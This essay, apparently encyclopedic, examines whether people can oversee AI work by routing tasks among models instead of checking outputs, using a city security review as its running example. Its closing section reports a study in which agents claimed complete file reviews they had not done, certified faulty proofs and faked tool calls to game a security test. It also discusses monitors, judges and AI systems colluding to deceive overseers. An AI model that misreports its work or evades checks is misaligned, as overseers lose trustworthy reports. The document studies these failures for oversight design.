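# Oversight by routing tasks among AI systems rather than checking outputs

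## Routing, orchestration and mixtures of models, and how choosing differs from checking

Model routing means choosing which of several AI systems will carry out each task. The router, which makes that choice, may be a person who opens one chatbot rather than another, or a program that reads each request and forwards it. The systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and respond to requests in ordinary language. They differ in price and speed, and one that writes good legal summaries may be poor at finding bugs in software. Engineers took up routing mainly to save money, since a cheap model can handle most easy requests.

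Routing also matters for human control of AI. People usually supervise hired work by checking the result. That method fails when an AI system does work that the person who requested it cannot judge, and choosing the system may be the only decision that person can still make. Some writers think that choosing well is enough. Others hold that somebody must still verify the result, while a third group holds that people can rely on a system that has done well in tests without checking each output.

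Suppose an official in a city's finance department, who cannot read code, must commission a security review of the city's billing system. Three AI systems are available: a large general-purpose model, a small cheap one, and one trained by its maker for security work. The chosen system will return a report listing weaknesses and how serious each one is, perhaps with a statement that the part handling card payments is secure. To the official, a bad report would look much like a good one. A programmer might discover a false alarm when trying to fix it, but the report would give no sign of a weakness it had missed.

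### Four ways of getting the review

The official can simply pick a model based on the makers' descriptions, the prices, a colleague's recommendation, and scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers). The official can't also try each model on a task whose answer they already know, as a careful buyer would, because they know no such task in this field. Once the official has picked a model, nobody evaluates its report unless the official finds someone to do it.

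A learned router takes over the picking. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey of the field, define routing as a single decision that maps a request to one model from the available pool. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, set out the usual construction. Developers take a large set of past requests, have every model in the pool answer each one, and mark the answers right or wrong. From these marks they train a predictor, which computes for a new request *q* and each model *m* an estimate *p*(*q*, *m*) of the probability that *m* will answer *q* correctly. A selector then sends the request to the model with the highest estimate. If money matters too, the selector can look for the highest value of

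*U* = (1 − λ) · *p*(*q*, *m*) − λ · *c*(*q*, *m*)

where *c* is the cost of the call, put on a comparable scale, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on cost.

The router's choice can depend heavily on λ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the router estimates a 70% chance of a correct review from the security model, 62% from the general one and 41% from the cheap one, at costs of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.05. With λ at 0, it picks the security model. With λ at 0.5, the three score 0.05, 0.06 and 0.18, so it picks the cheap model, even though it estimates that this model's review is more likely to be wrong than right. Whoever sets λ is therefore also making a decision about the city's security, possibly without knowing it.

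All of this happens before any model writes anything about the billing system. Lu and colleagues say such routers have to predict correctness "before observing any model response". The developers did evaluate outputs when they marked the training answers, but that was earlier and on other tasks, and nobody evaluates the official's report. They may have marked the training answers against ground truth (the known correct answer) or used a judge (a model or person that scores outputs). For comparison, Lu and colleagues define an oracle router, an imaginary router that has every model's marks in advance and so picks a correct model whenever the pool contains one. No real router working with the same pool can beat it.

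In a cascade, the cheap model writes the review first, a scoring program estimates how good it is, and if the score falls below a threshold, the request goes on to a larger model. *Doing More with Less* (2025), another survey, notes the drawback that a cascade may generate several answers to one request, while a router generates one. It also describes hybrids that can jump to any model in the pool. Older cascades try models in a fixed order. The system presented in *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) can stop or try any unused model after each answer, so the security model might come second for the official's request and third for somebody else's.

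The scorer may use a confidence score, the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, or the output of a separate verifying program. Most of the official's protection now depends on this scorer. A smoothly written review that misses the one serious hole may well clear the threshold, in which case the better models never get the code.

Wang and colleagues introduced the mixture of agents in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024). In this arrangement, all three models review the billing system, and another model, the aggregator, reads the three reports and writes a new one. A ranker would instead pick one of the three and pass it on unchanged. The term "mixture of agents" is easily confused with "mixture of experts". *VeriMoA* (2025), a paper on generating hardware designs, describes a mixture of experts as a design inside one model, in which a gate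 distributes the input among sub-networks, whereas a mixture of agents works on complete answers. Those answers can come from several runs of the same model.

With a mixture, every model gets the job, so the official has little left to choose. The aggregator in effect evaluates the reports by keeping some findings and dropping others. Weak aggregation can lose good material, according to *VeriMoA*. If only the security model found the hole, and the aggregator drops any finding missing from two of the three reports, the official will never hear of it.

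A router can also split any of these jobs into parts, assign the parts to AI systems and assemble the results. A router that does this is called an orchestrator, and the systems that carry out the parts are its subagents. It might give the login code to one model and the payment code to another. The orchestrator has to take in the subagents' outputs to assemble them, but it need not test whether they are right, and the official may not know that the job was split. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn organisations that delegating decisions to networks of agents reduces the opportunities for direct oversight.

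### Evidence about the worker and evidence about the work

Choosing happens before the work exists, so it can only use evidence about the AI system that will do it, such as its record on earlier tasks, its maker's reputation and its test scores. Checking uses evidence about the work itself. If an AI system has written a report on security weaknesses in billing code, for example, a checker can read the line where the report places a weakness, try the attack it describes, or go through the payment module again for anything the report missed.

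A track record is a rate, and this limits what choosing can do. If the security model gets nine reviews in ten right, the official who picks it has a 90% chance of a good report, and nothing in the record indicates whether this one is the tenth. A check can move that figure. Suppose that a competent reviewer passes 95% of good reports and 20% of bad ones. After a pass, the chance that the report is good is

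(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.98.

If the official does the reading but cannot read code, good and bad reports will pass at about the same rate. The two rates cancel, and the chance stays at 90%. Looking at an output is therefore not the same as checking it. Verification means establishing whether a particular piece of work is correct, or whether the worker did what it reported doing, and it requires a reader or program whose verdict depends on the answer.

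It also follows that choosing well depends on checking. The figure of nine in ten exists because someone who could judge security reviews checked a batch of them. The official is relying on that person's competence for a task the person never saw. If the billing system is unlike the software in the batch, the figure may not apply to it.

Names don't reliably show whether a system is choosing a model or checking an output. Moslem and Kelleher classify systems by when they make the decision. Some select a model from the request alone, before it generates anything, while others decide after a first response, based on its quality or confidence. Many working systems do both. Moslem and Kelleher classify BEST-Route, by Ding and colleagues, as routing, though it selects a model and a number of attempts, and then a second program scores the attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke,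 Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), whose proposal for control through specialised models relies on judges, also puts selection before and after the answer under one heading.

Cascades and mixtures are therefore not pure routing. Both depend on a scorer or an aggregator that processes the output, and if they turn out safer than a plain router, that component may be the reason rather than the choice of model. Confidence scores are a borderline case, because a score concerns a particular review but comes from the model whose review is in doubt. Another is Lu and colleagues' suggestion that future routers might use partial answers, which would add a little checking to the choice of model.

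Assignment is also only one part of delegation, which is handing over a task together with the authority to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability. It describes tasks partly by their verifiability, meaning how hard it is to validate the outcome and how many resources that takes. A mathematical proof is easy to validate, while open-ended research is hard. In the security review, a skilled person can often confirm a reported weakness by exploiting it, but no comparably simple test can confirm that nothing else is wrong.

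### From algorithm selection to model pickers

The idea of routing is older than language models. In *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue University technical report that appeared in print in 1976, Rice (1975) asked how to pick, from several algorithms for the same kind of problem, the one that will perform best on a particular problem. Rice proposed choosing based on measurable features of the problem, which requires some measure of performance. Performance is easy to measure when the algorithms compute integrals, because one can time them and measure the error, but the official has no such measure.

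Routers for language models appeared in 2023 and 2024. FrugalGPT, by Chen and colleagues, was a cascade that learned both the order in which to try models and the scoring rule for when to stop. Shnitzer and colleagues built a nearest-neighbour router, which finds the past requests most similar to a new one and looks up which models got those right. RouteLLM, by Ong and colleagues, chose between one strong model and one weak one. According to Moslem and Kelleher, its developers trained it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and added comparisons made by a language model. The votes record which answer people preferred, and voters who cannot read code would be no better able than the official to judge a security review.

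Developers can now buy ready-made routing, such as the model router in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. The router is a small trained program, separate from the language models it selects among. It analyses the whole request, including the earlier conversation, estimates which model in the pool will give the best result, and forwards the request to it. The customer can choose Quality, Cost or Balanced mode, with Balanced as the default. The customer can also restrict the pool to a list of models, and Microsoft advises having a security team approve the list so that it serves as a "compliance gate". Each response includes the name of the model that produced it. Microsoft's catalogue page, *Model router*, lists models from rival makers, including gpt-6.1-sol and claude-opus-5-5.

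OpenAI has repeatedly changed how much ChatGPT automates the choice of model. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that it turned ChatGPT into "a single auto-switching system", though paying users could still pick a model by hand. By October the router was also used for safety, sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that OpenAI thought would handle them better. In December the company removed automatic switching to its reasoning model for Free and Go users, writing in its *ChatGPT release notes* that this was to "maximize choice". In March 2026 automatic switching was an optional setting for users on the higher plans.

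Choosing a model can itself be difficult. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) described users who had to work out which combination suited them from a jumble of model names, reasoning levels and subscription tiers. A month later, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider that lets subscribers set how much thought goes into each response. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026), published in October, advises startups on matching the model to the workload. In the chat tab that month, a user's subscription largely determined which model handled a request. According to OpenAI, Plus and higher plans got GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go got GPT-6 Luna.

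OpenAI moved towards automation again with its dots, agents that keep working on a user's goals between conversations. At their launch in September 2026, dots ran on a single model, GPT-6 Astra. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, reported an OpenAI employee's announcement that dots would select the model for each job and switch models between parts of the same job. The user then need not choose the model. According to OpenAI's notes, a dot can "bring results back for your review", so reviewing is still left to the user, and the official cannot do it.

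An official using products like these could still decide which companies' models may handle the billing code, how much to spend, and whether a program chooses the model. The official could often find out afterwards which model wrote the report. But those decisions would have been the same whether the report was right or wrong. This leaves open what a person controls if they control only which model gets the task.

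## The case for control by choosing specialised models

Quirke and colleagues argue that choosing which model handles each request can give people a good deal of control. Their proposal, expert orchestration, replaces the single general-purpose chatbot with a large pool of models, many of them specialists. A separate judge scores the models on each quality that users care about, such as factual accuracy, legality, ethics or freedom from bias. The user says which qualities matter most for a request, and a router uses the scores to send the request to the most suitable model in an approved set.

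For the official who needs a security review and can't read code, the attraction is that the scheme asks only for things the official knows. The official can't tell whether a report is complete, but can certainly decide that completeness matters more than readable prose. A simple router of this kind would pick the approved model *m* with the highest value of

*V*(*q*, *m*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *s*ₖ(*q*, *m*)

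where *s*ₖ(*q*, *m*) is the score that the router expects judge *k* to give *m*'s answer to request *q*, and *w*ₖ is the weight that the user puts on that quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the router expects the security model to score 0.9 for completeness and 0.5 for readability, and the general model 0.7 and 0.9. With equal weights the general model wins, by 0.80 to 0.70. If the official puts a weight of 0.8 on completeness and 0.2 on readability, the security model wins, by 0.82 to 0.74. The official supplies the priorities, and the judges supply the knowledge of code.

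Quirke and colleagues also want judges who are independent of the model makers, because companies racing for the same market have an incentive to under-report the risks of their models. A company that sells routing, they argue, would earn more by measuring every model accurately. Six of the authors give Martian as an affiliation. According to *Martian*, a page of published personal notes, the company made its name selling model routers and now presents itself as a research organisation. The argument may still be right, but its claim about honest incentives is partly about the authors' own line of business.

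### Where the checking goes

Quirke and colleagues write that at present "judges evaluate models based on their responses to user queries". They mention an alternative, in which a model predicts which questions it will be able to answer, but the scheme they describe relies on judged answers. Expert orchestration therefore still requires telling good outputs from bad. Other models do this and, where the router chooses in advance, they do it earlier, on responses to other requests.

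Quirke and colleagues also use "expert orchestration" for systems in which several models answer a request and a judge picks the best answer. The protection then comes from the judge's check of the answers, as it does in a cascade. They cite RouterBench, a benchmark for routers, where a cascade's performance depended heavily on the quality of its judge.

Judging in advance gives experts time to test a judge against security reviews they have marked themselves. It also lets thousands of users share the cost, which no single finance department could afford. But the official now has to trust that the judge can recognise a good security review, and is no better able to confirm this than to confirm the review itself.

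### The argument in premises

The case for control by selection runs roughly as follows.

1. Specialist models are easier to test than generalists.
2. A narrow assignment limits what any one model can affect.
3. Users can swap out a model that proves untrustworthy.
4. Splitting a task into parts creates points at which somebody can monitor the work.
5. People already rely, reasonably, on human experts whose work they cannot assess.
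6. So people can control AI work that they cannot assess by choosing which models do it.

Quirke and colleagues state the first four more or less directly. They say only that people consult different human experts for different purposes, but the conclusion needs the stronger version. They add analogies from economics and biology, such as Adam Smith's division of labour. These may explain why specialists produce more, but not how a buyer can tell a good specialist from a bad one.

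There are several reasons to think specialised models are easier to test. A narrow field tends to have clearer measures of success and more questions with known answers. Testers have fewer kinds of input to try and can bring in a human expert on the subject. Developers can also repair one specialist without affecting the others, while retraining a generalist to fix one skill often damages another. These reasons are plausible for a model that reads dates off invoices. They are much weaker for the security model, because a narrow field doesn't always have known answers, and nobody has a complete list of the weaknesses in a real billing system to check the model's report against.

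Specialists are also not always as narrow as they look. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that many will be adapted from large general models, and see this as a strength because the specialist inherits the general model's abilities. But it may also inherit faults, and abilities that nobody tested because they were irrelevant to the job.

The premise about narrow assignments conflates a model's task with its access. If the city gives the security model a login that can change billing records, asking it only for a report does little to limit what it can do. Archestra, a company that sells access controls for AI agents, separates the two when describing how its product works with Martian's router. The router picks the cheapest capable model, and another layer determines which tools an agent may use and which data it may see. Archestra is promoting its product, but it is right that choosing a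 model does not set its permissions. A small task can also have large consequences, since the safety of the city's card payments may depend on the single report from the security review.

Being able to swap models is an advantage, because removing a model from a list takes far less work than retraining it. But somebody must first notice that the model is untrustworthy. If the official can't recognise a weakness the model missed, the model may stay on the list until a thief finds that weakness. Replacing the model also adds uncertainty, because a new model has little or no record for a router to use. Quirke and colleagues list this "cold-start problem" among their open questions.

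In their example of monitoring, one model writes a plan for a job, "supervisor" models review it, others estimate the resources needed, and specialists carry out the steps. *Networks of diverse models can aid alignment*, from Not Diamond, another company that builds routers, makes a similar case. People find it hard to interpret what happens inside a neural network, but they can read the messages that models send one another and place auditing models along the way. The company's example is Gandalf, a game in which the player tries to coax a password out of a chatbot, with more models supervising the conversation as the levels advance.

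A monitoring point is useful only if whoever monitors it understands the work, so six messages about login code would help the official no more than one report did. Records of which model did what can also mislead. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026), a study of systems in which several language models collaborate, reports that how often a system routes work to a model is a poor guide to how much that model matters. An overseer who concentrates on the busiest subagent may therefore miss one that matters more.

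Quirke and colleagues liken patching a general model for every field to making a general practitioner perform brain surgery. Patients who can't judge surgery are usually right to choose a neurosurgeon, but they also rely on other people's checks. Examiners license surgeons, colleagues watch them operate, hospitals track deaths and complications, and courts hear complaints. Most of these checks depend on people who can judge surgery. The paper also compares judges to the independent regulators of aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, who inspect particular plants and aircraft as well as approving designs. The human precedent therefore supports choosing an expert where others verify the expert's work, which is less than the conclusion claims.

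### Drexler's bounded services

When *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) appeared, many researchers pictured advanced AI as a single agent that would improve itself and pursue its own goals. Drexler instead expected developers to build more and more systems for bounded tasks, such as translating, driving or designing. One of these tasks would be to develop further systems. Together, these "comprehensive AI services" could do everything a general agent could, although no single service would need to be such an agent.

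Much of Drexler's safety argument anticipates expert orchestration. Developers could test a component separately before building it into a larger system whose goals might give the component reasons to deceive them. They could also reuse components with a long record and restrict the information each one receives. But Drexler did not assume that training and testing a component only on its own job would be enough. A driving system that learns only from roads may know little about children chasing balls, which are rare on roads but common on playgrounds, so learning from both places should make it safer on the road.

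Independent systems would also look for flaws in one another's proposals. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) divides the work into four jobs. Competing AI systems propose plans. Humans choose among them, advised by other AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and further AI systems monitor budgets, milestones and legal compliance and report to humans. People therefore base their decisions on AI systems' evaluations of the outputs. In the official's case, at least one more system would try to find what the security report had missed.

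In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of the idea, Drexler argues that trustworthiness comes from this structure, "not from guarantees that every component be reliable". The structure has to prevent the components from colluding to deceive people. Drexler argues that such collusion becomes harder when there are many systems with different histories and opposed roles, when they can't communicate freely, and when a single defector is enough to expose the deception.

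This part of the argument has weakened since 2019, because developers now often make specialised models by adapting a general one. A proposer, its critic and its monitor may therefore share a parent model and fail together without colluding. If the parent never learned to detect a certain kind of weakness in payment code, the security model may miss it and the critic may approve the report. A city that wants Drexler's protection would have to find out where its models come from, as well as what they are for.

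Drexler warned in the 2019 report that bounded services could help people build dangerous agents, that malicious people could use them, and that services working together might begin to behave like an agent nobody intended. He also expected AI systems that "please the people they harm". A router that learns from what users liked is exposed to this last danger.

### Building the judges

Quirke and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to combine multiple judges. A team worked on this question at a 48-hour hackathon that Martian ran with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. Faustino, a team member, explained the reasoning on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) reported the fuller experiment. Narmeen Oozeer of Martian co-wrote both this paper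 and the expert orchestration paper.

Each judge was a language model with a rubric, a written instruction about what to score and how. The truthfulness rubric uses a scale from 0 to 4 and caps the score at 0.9 if any core claim is demonstrably false. The team wrote ten rubrics, including ones for harmlessness, honesty, clarity and creativity. Faustino gives two reasons for using several judges: a model might learn a trick that earns high marks from one judge, and the judges' biases may partly cancel out.

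A router must combine the ten scores into one. If it takes the highest, a single faulty judge can give a bad answer the top score. An average is safer but can hide one judge's low score. If nine judges give an answer 3.6 out of 4 and the harmlessness judge gives it 0.4, the average is still 3.28.

The team therefore trained a function *f* to combine the scores. For each answer they took the judges' scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ and a target score *y*, and looked for the *f* that made the average of (*f*(*s*₁, …, *s*₁₀) − *y*)² as small as possible. One version, a generalised additive model, has the form

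*f*(*s*₁, …, *s*₁₀) = *g*₁(*s*₁) + … + *g*₁₀(*s*₁₀)

with a separate curve *g* for each judge, so that researchers can see how much each one counts.

The targets are hard to obtain because, as Faustino says, humans should ideally score the answers, which is expensive. The team instead had a language model play 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and score 2,000 answers from a public dataset, with one character drawn at random for each answer. The best learned function accounted for 58% of the variation in these scores, compared with 50% for the plain average of the ten judges, rescaled to match, and 35% for the best single judge. A simple linear fit reached 54%, which was more than half of the gain over the average. When the target was the mean score of all 14 characters, the best function's figure rose to about 70%, which suggests that disagreement among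 the characters had lowered it.

These figures measure agreement with simulated preferences, and an answer can please all 14 characters and still be wrong. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that their results use no human labels, and that training one set of AI evaluators to match another is circular. They cite work by Ashok and May suggesting that human labels for about a tenth of the data might be enough, but did not try this with their own judges. For security reviews, the human labellers would also need to be able to read code.

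The trained function also gave little weight to safety. Harmlessness, honesty and explanatory depth contributed least to its predictions, a result that Sprejer and colleagues call "a concerning finding for safety-critical applications". Perhaps few of the answers were harmful enough for the harmlessness score to matter. Whatever the cause, a router trained on such a function could give little weight to the judge that matters most to a cautious user. Letting users set the weights, as in expert orchestration, would help if the default settings did not override them.

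When the researchers distorted the judges' scoring scales in the same experiment, the learned functions held up much better than the plain average, whose performance fell by up to 40%. Systematic errors in the target scores did more harm. When biased versions replaced half of the characters, the share of variation explained fell below 40%. Mistakes by whoever supplies the labels can therefore affect every user of the router.

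Several papers from 2026 try to improve on this design. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) found that its single judges consistently leaned towards a favourable view of the software, and proposes dividing the work. An examiner lists the facts without scoring them, and a challenger argues the case against the software. Fixed rules keep the robustness score at 2 or below if the challenger's case includes a verified critical flaw, and cap the overall score if any one quality scores low. A similar rule would cut the 3.28 in the example above to 0.4.

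Adding judges may achieve little. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI systems for legal compliance, a panel without specialised roles scored 0.1 percentage points above a baseline of 61.7%. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) reports better results from calling each judge only for the kinds of case where that judge adds information. In one test, this method beat the full panel while using about three judges. But a router then also has to choose the judges, and someone needs cases with known answers to find out which judge helps with which kinds of case.

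On four benchmarks, *JudgePanel* (2026) found that even models trained specifically for judging did not consistently outperform general models. The paper's own judge, a fairly small model with special training, had the best average rank, so specialisation can work, but a buyer who relied on the label "specialist" would still often have chosen badly.

### Objections and replies

Quirke and colleagues answer several objections, including that general models, especially with tools such as search, may be good enough for most purposes. They reply that specialists consistently do better in high-stakes or knowledge-heavy fields, that huge models are wasteful for simple tasks, and that general models can't offer the same oversight. The claim about performance needs to be retested with each generation of models, since a new general model can overtake last year's specialist. If one general model were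 the best choice for nearly every request, the official would be back to using a single large model, and most of the safety argument would no longer apply.

Another objection is that orchestration could itself become centralised. A few companies might dominate the market for specialists, or the makers of the largest models might build the routing into their own products. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge this risk but offer no specific remedy. The risk is serious because their scheme requires independent judges. ChatGPT's automatic switching in 2025 chose among OpenAI's own models, and a company that routes tasks this way has little reason to let an outside judge send its customers to a competitor.

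The remaining objections are less serious. Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, which may weigh the good of society against profit, and the paper concedes that this complicates its account of incentives. It also accepts that calling several models can add delay and cost, but predicts that small specialists will look cheaper as the largest models grow. Another objection is that the scheme suits only language, but the paper says it could also cover images and speech.

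None of these objections addresses the possibility that the judge is wrong. Quirke and colleagues call for better methods of evaluating models, but they treat this as future research rather than a reason to doubt that selection gives control. A wrong judge is the official's most pressing worry. If the judge mistakes confident reports for thorough ones, it would lead the billing system to use the wrong model and give that model an excellent score, which would then be the reason for trusting it.

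## The case that delegation still needs verification

If somebody checks the security report, a mistake by the judge matters less, because the official no longer depends on the score alone. Some writers therefore hold that delegating work includes checking it as well as assigning it. They accept that a well-chosen model is more likely to do good work. But whoever delegates a job is still responsible for the result, and the model's good average performance does little to excuse a review that missed a vulnerability.

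Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop this view most fully. In their framework, a delegator decides who does the work, what that agent may do, who is responsible for the result, how to monitor progress, and what will count as proof of completion. The delegator and the agent may each be a person or an AI system.

### Authority and blame

Limiting an agent's authority is the easier part of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues want an agent to have only the permissions its task requires and, in high-stakes work, to lose them when the task ends. The city could let the security model read the billing code for an afternoon without giving it access to any records. If that model gives part of the job to a subagent, it can pass on only the permissions that part needs. An official who can't read code can still require these limits. They reduce the damage a bad agent can do, but they don't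 ensure that the report is correct.

An agent remains accountable for work it delegates, so the security model must answer for the work of a subagent it assigns to read the payment code. Nobody can expect the official to audit a subagent five levels down, so the framework adds "liability firebreaks". At these points an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. A language model has no money of its own to lose, so its acceptance of liability is worth only as much as the company or insurer behind it.

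Tomašev and colleagues also warn against the "moral crumple zone", where an organisation puts a person into the chain mainly to absorb the blame. An official who signs off a report they can't read is close to that position.

### Splitting a job until somebody can check it

Under the framework's strictest rule, "contract-first decomposition," a delegator hands over a task only if someone or something can precisely verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check. For example, because no test can settle whether the billing system is secure, the delegator would split that task into questions a program can test, such as whether a particular page returns a full card number or lets someone change a payment without logging in.

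The delegator can check the result directly or pay a trusted third party to do so. For some computations, the agent can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran a given program correctly on a given input, although this doesn't show that it was the right program for the job. Alternatively, several agents can judge the result, with a reward for those who side with the majority.

Writing the list of pieces also takes knowledge of security. If an orchestrator writes it, the official can see that every item is ticked but not whether an item is missing.

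Monitoring covers the time before the result arrives. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish following the process from inspecting only the outcome. They also distinguish asking the agent for updates from watching its effects, such as changes to shared files. In a chain of delegation, the delegator may never see the last agent. The agent in the middle then signs a report on its subagent's work and passes it up to the delegator. The report may still be false, because the signature proves only who made it.

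Finally, the framework bases trust on agents' records. Reputation is an agent's public history, while trust is one delegator's belief that the agent will do a particular task as intended. An agent with a strong history can still fall short of what a high-stakes task demands. New agents work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, and those with good records get more freedom and fewer checks. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy jobs. The record also includes the quality of the work "as judged by the delegator", which is a worse problem for the official. If the official marks a bad review as satisfactory, a tamper-proof ledger will preserve the mistake.

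### The price of a check

Checking takes time, and saving time is usually why people delegate. The business professor Ethan Mollick works out the trade-off in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* (2026). Suppose a job would take a person *H* hours. Writing the request takes *a* hours and evaluating the result takes *E*. With probability *p* the result is good enough, and otherwise the person does the whole job by hand. The expected time is then *a* + *E* + (1 − *p*)*H*, so the expected saving is

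*S* = *pH* − (*a* + *E*)

Mollick assumes a seven-hour job, a 72% chance of success and one hour of evaluation, and calculates a saving of three hours. Those inputs alone give 0.72 × 7 − 1 = 4.04 hours. The missing hour is presumably the time spent on the request, which Mollick mentions but doesn't quantify. Setting that time, *a*, to one hour gives an average saving of 3.04 hours. A success then saves five hours, and a failure adds two hours to the original seven.

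Now remove the evaluation. Nobody spends the hour, and since nobody discovers a failure, nobody redoes the work either. Only the hour of prompting remains, and the saving rises to six hours. For a hundred such jobs, the hours look like this:

| | With evaluation | Without evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requests | 100 | 100 |
| Evaluating results | 100 | 0 |
| Redoing failures | 196 | 0 |
| Total hours | 396 | 100 |
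| Failed jobs left in use | 0 | 28 |

About two thirds of the extra saving comes from leaving bad work in place. The person also has no idea which 28 jobs failed.

"Failed" here means that an expert ranked the model's result below a human's. The 72% comes from GDPval, a benchmark made by OpenAI. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experienced professionals in 44 occupations set tasks drawn from their own work. Other experts then compared unlabelled results from models and humans, and GPT-5.2 won or tied 72% of its comparisons. When experts looked again at an earlier model's losses, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3% catastrophic. If the same shares held for the 28 failures, about eight jobs in a hundred would be unfit for use and about one in 120 would be dangerous, and the official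 still wouldn't know which ones.

In the paper's measurements, the tasks took experts 404 minutes on average and a review took 109, nearly twice Mollick's hour. With a 72% success rate, these figures give a saving of about three hours, not counting the time to write prompts, so Mollick's answer is reasonable even though the stated inputs don't produce it. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 produced results 90 times as fast as the experts. Once they added the time to review the results and redo everything that didn't beat the human version, the speedup fell to 1.12 times. With GPT-4o, the experts would have been faster working alone.

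Even this calculation overstates how well checking works, because it assumes that the evaluator is always right. Pairs of human experts agreed on only 71% of GDPval comparisons, and they had two versions to compare, while someone who has delegated a job usually has only one. Mollick advises getting better at instructing and evaluating, both of which depend on knowing the subject. Mollick's business students built startup prototypes in four days, though few had ever coded. Mollick credits their ability to recognise when a financial model or a medical report was wrong.

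GDPval has since become less central. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model won or tied in 84.9% of comparisons, a rate that would raise the time saved in Mollick's example to nearly four hours. But OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, as the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted. In October the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped its own GDPval variant from its main index.

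OpenAI still uses the GDPval benchmark in research. Its *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published in December, found a correlation of 0.34 between a new model's gains on GDPval and growth in use across 19 kinds of business department, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Newer models still need to be evaluated. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

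### Taking the agent's word for it

The easiest substitute for checking an agent's work is to rely on its own account of what it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured how reliable such accounts are in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), using five file-review tasks called OverclaimBench. One task, almost the same as the official's, was to write a one-page brief on the security of a billing service with 100 files of code. The researchers had planted four defects in the code, including one that stored full card numbers. The other tasks were to review a cloud infrastructure, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's work from its backlog.

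Twelve models did the reviews, and software recorded which files each agent opened. The standard was lenient, since a file counted as touched if a single line unique to it reached the model. The billing service was also small enough to read in full. It would have filled 3.5% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models. A language model judge then compared each final report with the list of untouched files.

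In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, meaning the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and the report admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and the report omitted it | 213 | 42.0% |
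| Incomplete, and the report claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap did even worse, so a false claim isn't a sign of the worst work. But an honest report lets readers know that somebody should check the rest, which they wouldn't know from a false claim.

Choosing a better model would help only partly. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, but Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models within the Claude and GPT families reported their gaps more honestly. OpenAI had earlier trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, yet 93.6% of incomplete reviews from the GPT-5.6 models, which were released later, were still misleading.

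The recordings were much more informative than the reports. The model reported a defect 83.2% of the time when it had received every line needed to identify it, compared with 1.8% when some or all of those lines were missing. The official can therefore check the agent's work without knowing how to code, by comparing the list of files in the billing system with a log of the files the agent opened. The agent must not be able to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident in which agents tried to game a security test, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

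A review can be fully logged and still be poor, as the 32.4% in the table shows. In follow-up checks on the proof task, some agents read a faulty step and restated it in its correct form, then certified the proof and reported that they had checked it line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one they were given.

The planted defects also show a weakness in splitting work into checkable parts. Some were visible only to a reader who combined several files, and the researchers confirmed that a model given just some of those files didn't report the problem. A city that divided its billing code by file and verified each part perfectly could still miss such a defect.

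In a separate trial, Smyth and colleagues told six models either to use subagents or to work alone, with 600 runs under each instruction. With subagents, the agents reported 69.6% of planted defects, up from 49.9%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Across all runs, misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31%. Delegating within the job therefore improved the work but didn't make incomplete reports easier to spot. An orchestrator can also pass on a subagent's false claim without checking it.

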